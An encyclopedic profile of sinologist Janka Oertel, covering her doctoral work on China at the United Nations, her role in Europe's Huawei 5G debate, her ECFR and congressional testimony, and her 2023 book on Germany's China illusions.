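# Janka Oertel: career and writings on China and Europe

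## Studies, the United Nations and the first book, to the mid-2010s

Janka Oertel, born in Kiel in 1983, is a German political scientist and sinologist who writes on Europe's relations with China. She is a distinguished policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) and ran its Asia programme for almost six years, until late 2025. According to ECFR's profile *Janka Oertel*, she leads DARE*, a three-year project on European competitiveness and clean technology. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, and the foreign relations committee of the US Senate have both heard her as an expert witness, and newspapers including the *Financial Times* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* often quote her.

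The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), launched in 2007, is a pan-European think tank and, despite its name, not an EU body. Before joining it, Oertel was a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF), a transatlantic policy institute with an office in Berlin. Staff at foreign-policy think tanks in Berlin write short papers for officials and members of parliament, bring diplomats, business people and scholars together, often in private, and explain events to journalists. Their papers usually end with advice, which a doctoral thesis need not do.

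Oertel first studied China's conduct in the United Nations, asking how far outsiders can influence what Beijing does. Two terms from the European debate about China recur in her later work, but neither was in use when she began. The first is "systemic rival", which means that China promotes a different political order. The EU began to use it in 2019, when it described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. The second is "de-risking", which means reducing dependence on China in sensitive goods and technologies without ending trade with it.

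### Training and first posts

Oertel studied political science and sinology in Kiel and took her doctorate in Jena. China was then a minor specialism in Germany. In *Bewerbung*, her application for a Green party candidacy, Oertel (2023) remembered it as an "orchid subject", pretty to look at and a little useless. She also counted about 15 years of research and advisory work in Europe, Asia and the United States, which puts the start of her career around 2008. Her published biographies give no dates for the Kiel degree.

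The biographies also do not date her time at UN headquarters in New York, where she worked as a Carlo Schmid fellow, on a German scholarship for placements in international organisations. The byline of a paper she published in April 2011 lists her as a doctoral scholarship holder in the Asia research group of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin institute that advises the Bundestag and the federal government. The biographies call her a visiting fellow there.

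She completed her doctorate in February 2013. The author's note to Oertel (2013), in *Selbstbewusste Macht*, shows that by that spring she was a programme manager for international politics in the Berlin office of the Körber Foundation, a private foundation that organises political dialogue. She later became a programme director, responsible for the foundation's Asia activities and its Berlin Foreign Policy Forum, according to ChinaFile's *Janka Oertel* (2019). No source gives the date of the promotion. Her job was largely to convene people, and her biographies list no university post after the doctorate, so her one academic monograph came out after she had left academia.

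### Early papers on peacekeeping and sanctions

*Chinese and European Engagement in UN Peace Operations* (Oertel 2010), a twenty-page chapter, is the precursor of the thesis. It appeared alongside chapters on Iran's nuclear programme and Somali piracy in a volume on China, Europe and international security, edited by the Dutch scholar van der Putten and the Chinese scholar Chu. Peacekeeping became the dissertation's first case study, but without the pairing with Europe. Her first book has separate sections on the United States, Russia and the developing countries, but none on Europe, on which she later built her career.

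In February 2011, China voted for Security Council resolution 1970, which imposed sanctions on Muammar Gaddafi's regime in Libya. Many observers took the vote for a change of course. In an SWP paper that April, *China und das Sanktionsregime der Vereinten Nationen*, Oertel (2011) tested that reading by examining how China votes in the Security Council and whether it helps to enforce the Council's decisions.

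She did find changes in how China voted. In July 2006 its ambassador threatened a veto over North Korea's missile tests, but a few months later, after a nuclear test, China voted for far-reaching sanctions on its ally. In June 2010 it supported measures against Iran for the fourth time, although Iran was one of its most important oil suppliers.

China was less cooperative on enforcement. UN inspectors monitoring the arms embargo on Sudan found Chinese cartridge cases in Darfur with stamps showing they were made after 2005, when the embargo was already in force. The inspectors did not allege that the Chinese government or the manufacturers knew where the ammunition was going, but they regretted that Beijing showed no interest in clearing the matter up and had not supplied the export details they asked for. China disputed the attribution, demanded changes to the text and delayed publication.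 The findings were ready in autumn 2010, but the report came out in early March 2011, during the Libyan crisis, and few people noticed it.

Oertel concluded that China was weighing its interests case by case, more flexibly than before, and had not changed its policy on sanctions. The Sudan episode supports that argument better than the voting record does, because a vote for sanctions commits a country to little if nobody checks the cargo. She asked for clearer definitions of what sanctions cover and more open monitoring, and she wanted China held to its own claim to be a responsible power.

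### The argument of *China and the United Nations*

Oertel's thesis became the book *China and the United Nations*, which Nomos published in English in November 2014. The book covers the era of Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 until Xi Jinping took over in 2012 and 2013.

In the book, Oertel asks why a Chinese government so protective of sovereignty, and so absorbed in its own growth, would invest in an organisation that intervenes in other states. The People's Republic entered the UN only in 1971, when it took over the seat that Taiwan had held, and it did little there for two decades. In the 1980s it joined almost all the specialised agencies but did not take a leading role in any of them. Under Hu it became more active, sending peacekeepers, enlarging its mission in New York to almost 80 people, and securing the post of under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs.

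Oertel looks for the answer in domestic politics, rather than in the familiar view that rising powers take on larger roles or that other states draw them into shared rules. She takes what scholars of international relations call a liberal approach, a term unrelated to liberal politics. It explains a state's foreign policy goals by the domestic groups whose wishes the government has to take into account. To apply this to a one-party state, she uses research into authoritarian responsiveness, meaning how rulers who face no competitive elections still adjust to pressure from below.

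Oertel's list of actors begins with the party leadership, moves on to ministries, the People's Liberation Army and think tanks, and ends with companies, non-governmental organisations, public intellectuals and online media. Economic growth had increased the number of groups with a stake in foreign policy, and agreement among them had become harder to reach. *China and the United Nations* (2014) devotes 54 pages to domestic determinants and 20 to international ones, according to the page ranges in the publisher's listing.

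On this account, China's leadership uses the UN to strengthen its position at home. Her 2013 article, which covers the same ground and appeared a few weeks after she finished the doctorate, describes two ways this works. Recognition abroad as a responsible power adds to the Communist Party's legitimacy among Chinese citizens, and a peaceful international environment protects the economic growth on which the party bases its claim to rule alone. The US invasion of Iraq in 2003 without Security Council approval was an early opportunity, and Beijing tried to benefit from America's loss of standing by presenting itself as the attractive alternative.

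Oertel concludes in the book that foreigners' chances of influencing Chinese UN policy "remain limited", because decisions are made at the domestic level. Chinese preferences are therefore already largely formed when foreigners encounter them.

### Peacekeeping, step by step

Of the four cases, peacekeeping best illustrates Oertel's reasoning. She begins with the number of Chinese soldiers in UN missions, which rose from about 100 in 2002 to more than 2,100 in 2008 and 2009. In February 2013 China had 1,836, making it the fifteenth-largest of 114 contributors and by far the largest among the five permanent members of the Security Council. France ranked 24th, Britain 45th, the United States 60th and Russia 62nd.

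She then notes that Beijing had sent engineers and medical officers, whose skills allow other contingents to do their work, but up to that point no combat troops. This choice kept political risk low and earned China a good reputation.

One motive is that the army gets practice in the field and a more peaceful image. Another is some protection for trade routes and for state-owned and other companies with investments in unstable regions, above all in Africa. A third is that the leadership can present China to its citizens as a country that carries out the duties of a great power.

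Her most telling evidence is the funeral of the Chinese peacekeepers who died in the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti while serving with the UN mission there. They received the highest military honours, and state television broadcast the ceremony live. Hu Jintao attended, as did Xi Jinping and Li Keqiang, the next generation of leaders. Oertel argues that the leadership deliberately created this attention and used it to feed nationalist feeling and to show that China was ready to make sacrifices for world peace.

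The last step is the limit. China still insisted that the host state consent to a mission, and it remained wary of coercion.

The funeral shows that the leadership knew how to use peacekeeping at home, but not that it sent the troops for the sake of the home audience, since a government can make use of deaths it never planned for. The army, the companies and the party all gained from the same policy, so the same deployments would also be expected if the leadership were simply pursuing the national interest. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which domestic groups wanted different policies and the stronger group prevailed. The article does not offer such a case for peacekeeping.

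### Intervention, development and the environment

The second case concerns the responsibility to protect, a principle that UN members endorsed in 2005. It holds that the international community should act through the UN if a state is unable or unwilling to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. China voted for resolution 1970 on Libya, which referred explicitly to the principle. In March 2011, while holding the presidency of the Council, China abstained on resolution 1973, which authorised force. Hu apparently had serious misgivings about air strikes. Over Syria in 2012, Beijing refused to risk another mandate that Western governments might use to pursue regime change, even if that meant a wider civil war.

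Libya fits the book's conclusion less well than peacekeeping does. In 2011 Oertel had called the position of the African Union, the Arab League and the other Council members decisive for China's decision to support sanctions, so outsiders did matter. Beijing may have listened to them only because it already disliked Gaddafi, who had cultivated contacts with Taiwan and whose foreign minister had stirred up African misgivings about Chinese investment. Even so, the case suggests that African and Arab governments could sometimes change China's position when Western governments could not.

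The third case deals with the Millennium Development Goals, eight targets for 2015 on poverty, health and related matters. As a self-declared developing country, China was bound only by the first seven, since the eighth obliged rich states to provide aid, debt relief and technology. Beijing nevertheless helped poorer countries voluntarily. In Oertel's reading, this supported its claim to be first among equals in the developing world and softened criticism of its pursuit of raw materials in Africa. China's own reduction in poverty, which accounted for much of Asia's progress, backed up that claim and gave the country what she calls "street credibility".

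Sustainability, the fourth case, was the weak part of that record. The leadership would not put environmental aims ahead of growth, because its legitimacy depended on growth, and it backed international agreements only hesitantly. Yet pollution was driving tens of thousands of protests a year, and environmental protection had become a central domestic issue for Xi's new team. This case supports her thesis most directly of the four, because it shows public pressure for a policy that UN conferences had failed to bring about.

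### How much can outsiders do?

*The China Quarterly*, an academic journal, reviewed *China and the United Nations* in September 2015. Oertel herself raises the hardest case for the book's conclusion. She writes in the 2013 article that other governments pressed China into supporting a peacekeeping mission in Darfur before the 2008 Olympic Games in Beijing. A study from CIPS, a research centre in Ottawa, also cites Darfur as the most notable case of China adjusting its foreign relations after criticism, since Beijing helped persuade Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, to tolerate the mission.

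Oertel argues that reputation was one of the few things outsiders could use to put pressure on China. The Games were meant to present China as a modern power and to consolidate the party's rule, so threatening them put at risk something the leadership valued at home. This reconciles Darfur with the thesis, but if every success of foreign pressure counts as domestic politics because the leadership cared about its standing at home, hardly any event could refute the claim. It is easier to defend, and more useful to a diplomat, to say that pressure works when it affects something the party needs for its own purposes, and that such occasions are rare.

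Later research has also emphasised reputation. In a 2020 chapter titled *UN Peace Operations*, the political scientist Rosemary Foot explains why Chinese support grew even as missions became more dangerous and intrusive. She finds that the good reputation China earned there helped it promote its own ideas about what brings peace and security. Her account is compatible with Oertel's, but it treats reputation as a means of influence inside the UN, whereas Oertel had stressed its value to the party at home.

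Some of the book's premises are now dated. Oertel described a fragmented system in which more and more groups had a say, but Xi has since drawn decisions back to the party's centre and to himself. Her argument for the primacy of domestic politics does not depend on that fragmentation, but her account of bargaining among many actors does. In 2013 she expected Xi to continue Hu's course and to use the UN more actively to advance China's own preferences. She was also more hopeful than her later readers might expect. The article's subtitle states that stronger Chinese engagement can benefit both sides, and she thought concessions, even on human rights, would become more likely as China exposed itself to international criticism. She wrote that a confident China committed to the UN could strengthen the organisation, but that it would lack the credibility to do so until it carried out deep political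 reforms at home.

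## From the Huawei dispute to the Asia programme, 2018 to 2023

In her first book, Oertel examined how far foreigners can influence Beijing. At GMF in Berlin, she turned to decisions that Europeans could make themselves. Her biographies don't give a starting date, but she was there by early March 2019, when a GMF notice, *Janka Oertel talks to Deutsche Welle about the Hanoi Summit*, introduced her as a transatlantic fellow. By October she was a senior fellow in its Asia programme. She became known through the dispute over whether Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, should supply Europe's fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks.

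Germany was late to take up the question of Huawei. In December 2018 Benner (2018), the head of a Berlin think tank, complained in *Germany Is Soft on Chinese Spying* that the German regulator had published the terms of its 5G auction without any security condition. New Zealand had shut Huawei out that same week, following Australia and the United States. Washington and Beijing then both put pressure on Europe. Rühlig, Seaman and Voelsen (2019) recount in *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry* that the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, warned allies they would lose access to American intelligence if they dealt with Huawei. China's ambassador to the EU spoke of "serious consequences" for economic and scientific cooperation if Europeans gave in to the Americans.

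### Security, dependence and cost

A mobile network has a core, which directs traffic, and a radio access network, which consists of the base stations that phones connect to. Much of a 5G network runs on software, so an operator needs its supplier for updates and repairs for as long as the equipment is in use. The security worry is that a supplier could use this continuing access to copy data or shut the network down, and a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

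Europe's dependence on Chinese suppliers was a separate worry. Only Huawei, Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia supplied the radio equipment for 5G. Oertel (2020) told a US commission in her testimony, *The Chinese View of Strategic Competition with the United States*, that Chinese equipment often made up more than half of the older radio networks in Europe, and all of them in a few EU countries. She attributed Huawei's low prices to subsidies and a protected home market, and feared these prices would drive Ericsson and Nokia out of business.

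Banning Huawei, however, would be expensive. In *The Future of Huawei in Europe*, an October 2019 debate on the website ChinaFile, Sacks noted that some operators would have to remove as much as half of their networks. *Towards a common 5G strategy*, a paper from King's College London, cites estimates of a two- to three-year delay and billions of pounds in lost revenue for Britain. German ministers also had to consider the risk of Chinese retaliation against Volkswagen, Daimler and Siemens, which relied heavily on the Chinese market.

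### From doubt to exclusion

Oertel's early comments on the dispute were cautious. She and Jonas Parello-Plesner were guests on GMF's podcast *Huawei or the Highway*, and the former US ambassador Shinn (2019) summarised their conversation on 5 March in *What is Huawei's 5G Security Threat?*. Both guests said the problem was much broader than Huawei, and acknowledged that nobody knew how serious the threat was or how much a ban would add to costs. On CSIS's podcast *Debating China's 5G Infrastructure in Europe*, also from her time at GMF, she discussed the economic and political risks of excluding Chinese suppliers and the risks of admitting them.

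By October she was much firmer. On 9 October the EU published a joint risk assessment of 5G, based on reports from its member states. In the ChinaFile debate, Oertel praised it for treating a supplier's home country as a security matter, especially if that country has "no legislative or democratic checks and balances". She wrote that China was the only country to which this applied.

Six days after the assessment, Berlin published a draft security catalogue that admitted any supplier that signed a declaration of trustworthiness. The draft limited any one supplier to two-thirds of a network, but Benner pointed out that Huawei could then provide two-thirds and ZTE the rest. Oertel accused Germany of putting its immediate economic interests ahead of Europe's security, and ended with the advice "don't underestimate Brussels—but beware of Berlin". Her article in *Foreign Policy* that month was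 headlined "Germany Chooses China Over the West".

Oertel (2019) gave her fullest explanation that December in an interview, *Wir müssen China größer denken!* ("We need to think bigger about China"). She said 5G was a geopolitical question rather than a technical one, because nobody knows a network better, or has more access to it, than its manufacturer. An operator therefore has to trust the manufacturer, and she doubted that it made sense to trust companies controlled by an authoritarian one-party state. She also found it "schizophrenic" that Europe talked of technological autonomy while hindering Ericsson and Nokia at home. She acknowledged the fears of German business, saying that Beijing had already used economic pressure against Australia and Canada and that a harder line could cost German jobs.

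British officials and operators were promoting a compromise that would keep Huawei out of the network core but let it supply base stations. In January 2020, in ECFR's *Europe and China after Brexit*, Oertel called this "not a feasible option". 5G moves computing from the core into the base stations to speed up responses, so restricting only the core protects less and less of what matters. Base stations are also exposed because they handle communications unencrypted at one point so that police can lawfully intercept them.

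Britain chose the compromise anyway, barring Huawei from sensitive parts of the network and capping its share of the rest at 35 per cent, according to Freshfields' *EU initiative on secure 5G networks*. In July it reversed course, banning operators from buying new Huawei equipment after the end of the year and requiring them to remove existing equipment from their 5G networks by 2027, according to Aspenia Online's *London calling Huawei out* (2020). The reversal was consistent with Oertel's argument but did not confirm it, because the government's stated reason was that new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on.

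The EU came closer to her view. On 29 January 2020 the Commission presented a "toolbox" of measures agreed with the member states. It recommends restricting high-risk suppliers in all sensitive parts of a network, including the access network, and replacing their equipment gradually, as it wears out. In ECFR's *On 5G, Brussels is up to the job*, Oertel called the gradual approach reasonable. She therefore supported a managed phase-out of Chinese equipment rather than the immediate ban that Washington wanted.

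### The case against exclusion

Opponents of a ban could point out that no misuse had been proven. The telecoms analyst David Kennedy told DW, in *My way or the Huawei?*, that nobody had reported a backdoor in Huawei equipment. Rühlig and colleagues found no proof, as of June 2019, that the Chinese government had used the company's technology to harm Western societies.

Operators also had technical alternatives to a ban. They can have equipment audited and combine several suppliers, so that an attack on one product does not bring down the whole network. End-to-end encryption keeps messages unreadable to whoever controls the network. Britain had taken a similar approach for 15 years, testing Huawei products in a special centre. A ban can itself damage security. For example, US sanctions threatened to leave some rural American operators without security updates after 90 days.

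Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a specialist in network security, thought the focus on Chinese suppliers was "ill-advised". The EU's own assessment lists a shortage of trained security staff and poor rules on remote access, and banning Huawei would fix neither. *Whom to trust in a 5G world*, a paper from interface, similarly argues that the search for a "smoking gun" in Huawei's code drew attention away from the larger task of securing networks.

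These are good reasons to do more than exclude Huawei, but they do not answer Oertel's main point. She had written in October 2019 that the integrity and availability of networks mattered more than confidentiality, and encryption protects the content of messages but cannot keep a network running. Kleinhans conceded that Beijing could always exploit a supplier's legitimate access, and that technical measures "cannot meaningfully reduce this risk". The underlying disagreement was about how likely Beijing was to do so, which is a political judgement, and how much Europe should pay to guard against it. Neither of Oertel's two ECFR articles estimates the cost. Rühlig and his co-authors settled on "geopolitics light", which combines technical safeguards with some political tests for suppliers.

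### What Germany and the EU decided

The German government split by ministry rather than by party. The foreign ministry and the intelligence services wanted to limit Chinese suppliers, while the economics ministry and the chancellery feared retaliation. MERICS's *Europe's backlash against Huawei has arrived* describes how members of Chancellor Angela Merkel's own party, led by Norbert Röttgen, then rebelled against her plan to let Huawei in. Oertel credited the Bundestag with changing the course of the debate.

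A German law of 2021 gave the interior ministry power to prohibit components from suppliers it does not trust. In July 2024 the ministry and the operators agreed that the operators would remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the 5G core by the end of 2026 and replace the two companies' management systems in the access and transport networks by the end of 2029. The agreement sets no date for removing Chinese antennas. Germany has thus kept a version of the distinction between core and base stations that Oertel called an illusion, although the 2029 deadline covers the software that controls the base stations. The EU toolbox was only advice to member states, but in January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks compulsory.

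### The move to ECFR

Oertel moved from GMF to ECFR between 18 October 2019, when ChinaFile still listed her at GMF, and 18 December, when the interview introduced her as director of ECFR's Asia programme. ECFR says that she "rebuilt" the programme, which had lost staff. Angela Stanzel, a senior fellow who edited its *China Analysis* series, had left by December 2018 for the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, according to AGI's *Angela Stanzel*. Under Oertel the programme analysed EU-China relations, brought officials and experts together, and built contacts with countries in the Indo-Pacific. ECFR's researchers and survey data from across the EU let her compare national debates that she had previously followed mainly from Berlin.

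She took over a few weeks before the pandemic, which quickly changed what Europeans thought of China. ECFR's *China, Europe, and covid-19 headwinds* reports that views worsened markedly in eight of the nine countries ECFR polled in 2020. According to Vock's *How European views on China are hardening in the wake of Covid-19*, 62 per cent of respondents in France said their opinion had worsened and only 6 per cent said it had improved, while 48 per cent in Germany reported a worse view.

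### A new consensus on China?

Oertel was the sole author of ECFR's *The new China consensus*, published in September 2020. ECFR and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, had held roundtables and interviews with experts, officials and members of parliament in Bulgaria, France, Italy, Poland and Spain. Oertel combined the findings with ECFR survey data on the wider EU.

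She found that governments increasingly shared the same complaints: China had not opened its market as the EU had, and promised investment had not arrived, even in countries that had signed cooperation agreements with Beijing. Repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong added to their disappointment. In most countries the main parties agreed on China policy, which in her view made a sudden reversal unlikely. Governments could no longer use their disagreements "as a pretext for inaction".

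EU member states trusted each other rather less, and many suspected France of using the EU to increase its own power and Germany of shaping China policy to suit its exporters. Oertel designed her recommendations to give the other members a larger role. She proposed a China task force under the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, a public register of national governments' talks with China, and a research unit to help countries with few China specialists. She also wanted EU leaders to devote a set number of their meetings to China alone.

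The evidence for a shared diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for a consensus on what to do. It covers only five of the 27 member states and leaves out Hungary, whose government was the most open to Beijing. An early test came on 30 December 2020, when the EU and China announced an investment agreement in principle, with Merkel as its main sponsor. Oertel had told the US commission in June that a deal that year seemed unlikely. The agreement later stalled, and by 2023 it was on hold.

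Her other main paper of 2020, *Climate superpowers*, dealt with climate, the subject diplomats most often named as one where Europe and China were still partners. She wrote it with Jennifer Tollmann and Byford Tsang of the climate think tank E3G, and it was published that December. They argued that "partnership" no longer described relations even on climate, because cutting emissions had become a contest over industries.

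They argued that China's interest in clean technology had much to do with security and industrial power. China imported more than 70 per cent of its oil, most of it through the Strait of Malacca, which an enemy could close in a war. By 2020 it made about three-quarters of the world's solar panels and 77 per cent of its lithium batteries, and Xi Jinping had called for "trump cards" in new energy that would make foreign supply chains depend on China. Yet half of the coal plants under construction worldwide were also Chinese. The three authors therefore welcomed Xi's promise of September 2020 to make China carbon neutral before 2060, but wanted the EU to set benchmarks for credible action and invest in its own green industries. They also saw the danger of a trade war, recalling the temporary duties the EU put on Chinese solar panels in 2013.

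### Testimony in 2020

Oertel gave evidence on both sides of the Atlantic within a week. On 24 June 2020 she first testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She said that Europe had become "the key battleground" for China in its competition with the United States. EU countries set their own telecoms security rules, and she warned that the differences between them let Beijing put pressure on one government at a time. She thought NATO, whose leaders had first named China as a challenge in December 2019, could build cyber capabilities that the EU lacked.

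She also said that US tariffs and the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal had alienated Europeans who shared many of Washington's complaints about China. She called keeping an equal distance from both powers "neither feasible nor desirable" for Europe, but said that lost trust reduced the scope for joint action. Among other things, she asked Congress to require an assessment of how US trade measures against China affect European companies, and proposed a joint commission of American and European lawmakers on Chinese trade practices.

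Five days later the Bundestag's Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on China. Oertel was one of seven experts on the invitation list (*Liste der einzuladenden Sachverständigen*, 2020). The others included MERICS director Mikko Huotari, Stefan Mair of the Federation of German Industries and Angela Stanzel, by then at SWP.

### Before the Senate in 2023

On 7 June 2023, two months before her book on Germany's illusions about China appeared, Oertel testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's subcommittee on Europe. In her written statement, *Aligning transatlantic approaches on China*, Oertel (2023) argued that Europeans speak about China with different voices but need not be divided in what they do. She described Beijing's support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a turning point, above all in central and eastern Europe, where it touched on fears for national survival. She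 also wrote that China's leaders see Europe as a battleground in their competition with the United States, while the European public does not, or not yet. In her view, EU and US aims were converging around de-risking, but without concrete policies the word could become "a banner to hide behind".

She supported her point about the public with a poll ECFR had conducted that April in 11 EU countries. On average, 62 per cent of respondents wanted their country to stay neutral in a conflict over Taiwan, and 23 per cent wanted it to support the United States. If China supplied Russia with weapons or ammunition, 41 per cent favoured sanctions on China even at serious cost to Western economies. Support for sanctions reached 56 per cent in Sweden and 51 per cent in the Netherlands. Germans split almost evenly, with 37 per cent for sanctions and 38 per cent for protecting the economy. Between a fifth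 and nearly two-fifths of respondents in each country were undecided.

Oertel took the 41 per cent as a sign that opinion changes once people see a direct connection to their own lives. The poll cannot show this, because its questions covered two different wars and two different responses. People may accept sanctions over Ukraine and still want no part in a war over Taiwan. Her conclusion that governments should explain why neutrality would be impossible is a policy argument, and most respondents did not share its premise.

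### Was European unity holding?

Oertel told the senators that European positions were "relatively united" and steadily hardening, and that President Emmanuel Macron's recent visit to China had not changed the trend. As evidence, she listed EU measures that she called "real, impactful and here to stay", including foreign investment screening, the anti-coercion instrument (which lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion), rules on foreign subsidies and the 5G toolbox.

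Some of it was not yet in place. She herself described outbound investment screening as "plans", and the Commission had proposed the Critical Raw Materials Act only that March. The 5G toolbox was more than three years old, but the Commission found in its progress review of 15 June 2023 that only ten member states had restricted high-risk suppliers.

Noah Barkin of the research firm Rhodium Group and Andrew Small of GMF, who later succeeded her at ECFR, testified with her. Barkin agreed that Europe's line had hardened and that its convergence with Washington was "more than just rhetorical". But according to the official record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Aligning Transatlantic Approaches on China* (2023), he warned that the hardening could hide differences between the 27 members and even within governments. He placed Lithuania at one end, Hungary at the other, and France and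 Germany in between, with Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition divided over how far and how fast to change course. Senator Pete Ricketts, the subcommittee's senior Republican, saw a "divide in Europe" and criticised leaders who took large business delegations to Beijing.

Oertel appeared again before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 15 June, on a panel about strategic issues at its *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023). The chairs there were also more doubtful than she had been in the Senate. James Mann called it an open question how long the transatlantic alignment would outlast the war in Ukraine. His co-chair, Aaron Friedberg, noted that some Europeans still thought they could remain neutral over Taiwan. The ECFR poll suggests that this was the majority view.

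Her claim holds for the laws the EU was passing, which governments had to agree on in Brussels but which had so far involved little sacrifice for most of them. It had not been tested where unity would involve large sacrifices. Oertel acknowledged this in the same statement, saying that the longer the war and the economic strain lasted, the more countries such as Germany might slow de-risking for short-term relief. German companies had made 84 per cent of the EU's direct investment in China the year before, according to Barkin's figures, so they had the most to lose if Beijing retaliated.

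## The book on Germany's China illusion and the bid for the European Parliament, 2023 to 2025

On 31 August 2023, less than three months after Oertel's Senate testimony, the Munich publisher Piper released her *Ende der China-Illusion* ("End of the China Illusion"), a book for general readers on why Germany found it so hard to change course on China. The German government adopted its first China strategy the same summer. Her first book had explained Chinese policy by China's domestic politics, while the new one is as much about the Germans and the beliefs they kept after the evidence no longer supported them.

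### The beliefs and where they came from

Oertel lists the beliefs in an extract published days before the book in Table.Media's newsletter issue *Chen Qiufan on AI + Statistics disappeared + Janka Oertel*. Many are claims that the Communist Party repeats until hardly anyone questions them: that it lifted 400 million people out of poverty, that China has never attacked and colonised another country, and that China does not want to export its system. Others are that China is not Russia, that climate action is impossible without Chinese cooperation, and that "decoupling", or cutting economic ties, is impossible.

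She does not treat all of these as simple falsehoods. On poverty, she disputes who deserves the credit. According to *Ende der China-Illusion*, a review for a journal of Chinese studies (Fulda, 2023), she argues that China grew rapidly in spite of the party rather than because of it. On decoupling, she objects that Germans present a political choice as a law of physics. Before 2022 they would also have called it impossible to give up Russian gas within a year. If decoupling is merely undesirable, she asks for whom, and how the costs and risks change as China grows stronger. The gas comparison shows that a government can do in an emergency what it had previously ruled out, but it is a poor guide to the cost of decoupling, because gas is a single commodity and most of German industry uses Chinese goods.

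Among those who helped the party spread these ideas, Oertel mentions entrepreneurs who raved about Chinese speed, politicians who watched robot demonstrations in China and came home predicting the decline of the West, and experts who invoked Chinese culture to dismiss broader criticism of the party as presumptuous. Germans were receptive because doing business with China was profitable. The United States had lost industrial jobs to China, but Volkswagen built cars there for Chinese customers without cutting jobs in Wolfsburg, and "everyone could feel like a winner".

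On publication day she discussed the book with Shalini Randeria, rector of the Central European University, in *Janka Oertel on "The End of the China Illusion" (Part 1)*, from Democracy in Question?. Randeria asked why European governments had overlooked their growing dependence. Oertel considered but set aside the cynical answer that governments do what companies want. She thought German governments from Helmut Schmidt's to Angela Merkel's sincerely believed in "change through trade", the idea that commerce would draw China closer to the West politically. She said Westerners were "almost a bit drunk by our own success" after winning the Cold War, and that disillusionment came late because business stayed good for so long.

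The first loud warning came from business in January 2019, when the Federation of German Industries (BDI) published a position paper that described "systemic competition" with China. Oertel calls this the moment when the story of China's rise without losers ended, and finds it remarkable that the warning to politicians came from such a conservative association.

### Xi's economic and military aims

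By 2023 Oertel thought that many Western observers were wrong to assume that the Chinese Communist Party could rule only as long as it made people richer. She apparently included herself, as she had come close to the same assumption in her work on the UN, where she described growth as the basis of the party's claim to rule alone. In her view, the party under Xi Jinping was prepared to give up growth for political control. Her main example in the interview is the technology sector, where Xi wiped out billions in market value by stopping a share listing and putting companies under regulatory scrutiny. She thinks he had watched Facebook, Google and Amazon become centres of power outside the state and did not want the same in China.

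Xi wants to make China less dependent on other countries while increasing their dependence on China. In *Ende der China-Illusionen*, a review for the strategy journal *Sirius*, Krause (2024) summarises the book's chapter on the economy. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 but never opened its markets as it had promised. Foreign companies therefore face worsening conditions inside China and subsidised Chinese rivals everywhere else. Oertel sees the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, as part of the same pattern, though she thinks people often overrate it. She thinks the renminbi is unlikely to replace the dollar.

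Oertel does not credit Beijing with a master plan. The book describes the handling of the pandemic as a grave error and criticises the party for restraining the private companies with the most promising technology. In the interview she cited youth unemployment of 21 per cent and said the party makes mistakes all the time. But she warned Europeans against waiting for the Chinese economy to stall, given how quickly its companies had come to dominate electric vehicles. She said that whatever happens in China over the next 15 years will affect Europe, which Mao's experiments had not.

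In the chapter on the military, Oertel writes that the People's Liberation Army has three purposes: to keep the party in power at home, to exercise power in the region and to be present around the world. She thinks Europeans are wrong to believe that China's leaders avoid risk. In the South China Sea and around Taiwan, those leaders take small steps, each too minor to provoke a war, and so create what she calls "a new reality". She wants Europeans to discuss China as a threat to their own security.

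Oertel disputes the saying that China is not Russia by pointing to what happened after the two governments issued a joint statement on 4 February 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that month, and many Europeans expected Beijing to back away. She told *Democracy in Question?* that trade between the two countries instead rose by 80 per cent in a year, Xi made a state visit to Moscow and the Chinese defence minister spent weeks in Russia. She does not claim that Beijing wanted the war, since Ukraine was a useful trading partner and had supplied the hull of China's first aircraft carrier. But a weaker Russia that depends on China makes China's northern border safer.

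Oertel argues that old grievances need not divide China and Russia, since France and Germany also overcame a terrible past. The comparison answers the argument from history, but it is no reason to think the partnership will last once the war is over or Moscow begins to resent its dependence.

### Climate as a contest

Oertel called her view of climate policy the most counterintuitive part of the book. That view built on her 2020 paper about the industrial contest over emissions. She said she had become suspicious because the diplomats all named climate as the area for partnership with China.

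Oertel accepts that the world cannot stop warming unless China cuts its emissions, but she says no partnership brings this about. Governments decide at home to close coal plants, connect wind farms to the grid and pay for batteries, and since the Paris Agreement each country has had its own targets. Xi announced China's targets himself at the UN General Assembly, and she thinks this obliges the whole party and government to meet them. Floods, droughts and a vulnerable coast also give Beijing its own reasons to act. Oertel argues that foreign governments can speed up the cuts by competing for the same markets, so that Chinese companies profit from moving faster, and she hopes for "a race to the top".

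The book describes what Europe stands to lose in that race. China was installing renewable energy faster than any other country, and Oertel expected its emissions to fall clearly from 2030. Chinese wind and solar manufacturers undercut European ones on price and often make better products, and China has a near-monopoly on rare earths and their processing. This complicates her argument, because cheap Chinese panels help Europe cut its emissions while ruining its manufacturers. If Europe keeps the panels out to save its industry, its energy transition will cost more, at least for a time. Competition helps the climate most if several competitors survive, but by 2023 Europe had already lost most of its solar industry.

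### What she proposes, and who would pay

Oertel wants a German policy that studies China's weaknesses as closely as its strengths and makes use of the Chinese Communist Party's mistakes. She asks for closer coordination within Europe and with Washington, a debate about red lines for Chinese support to Russia, and more conditions on German dialogue and cooperation with China. Above all, she wants Germany to reduce its dependence on Chinese products, a step she considers expensive but unavoidable.

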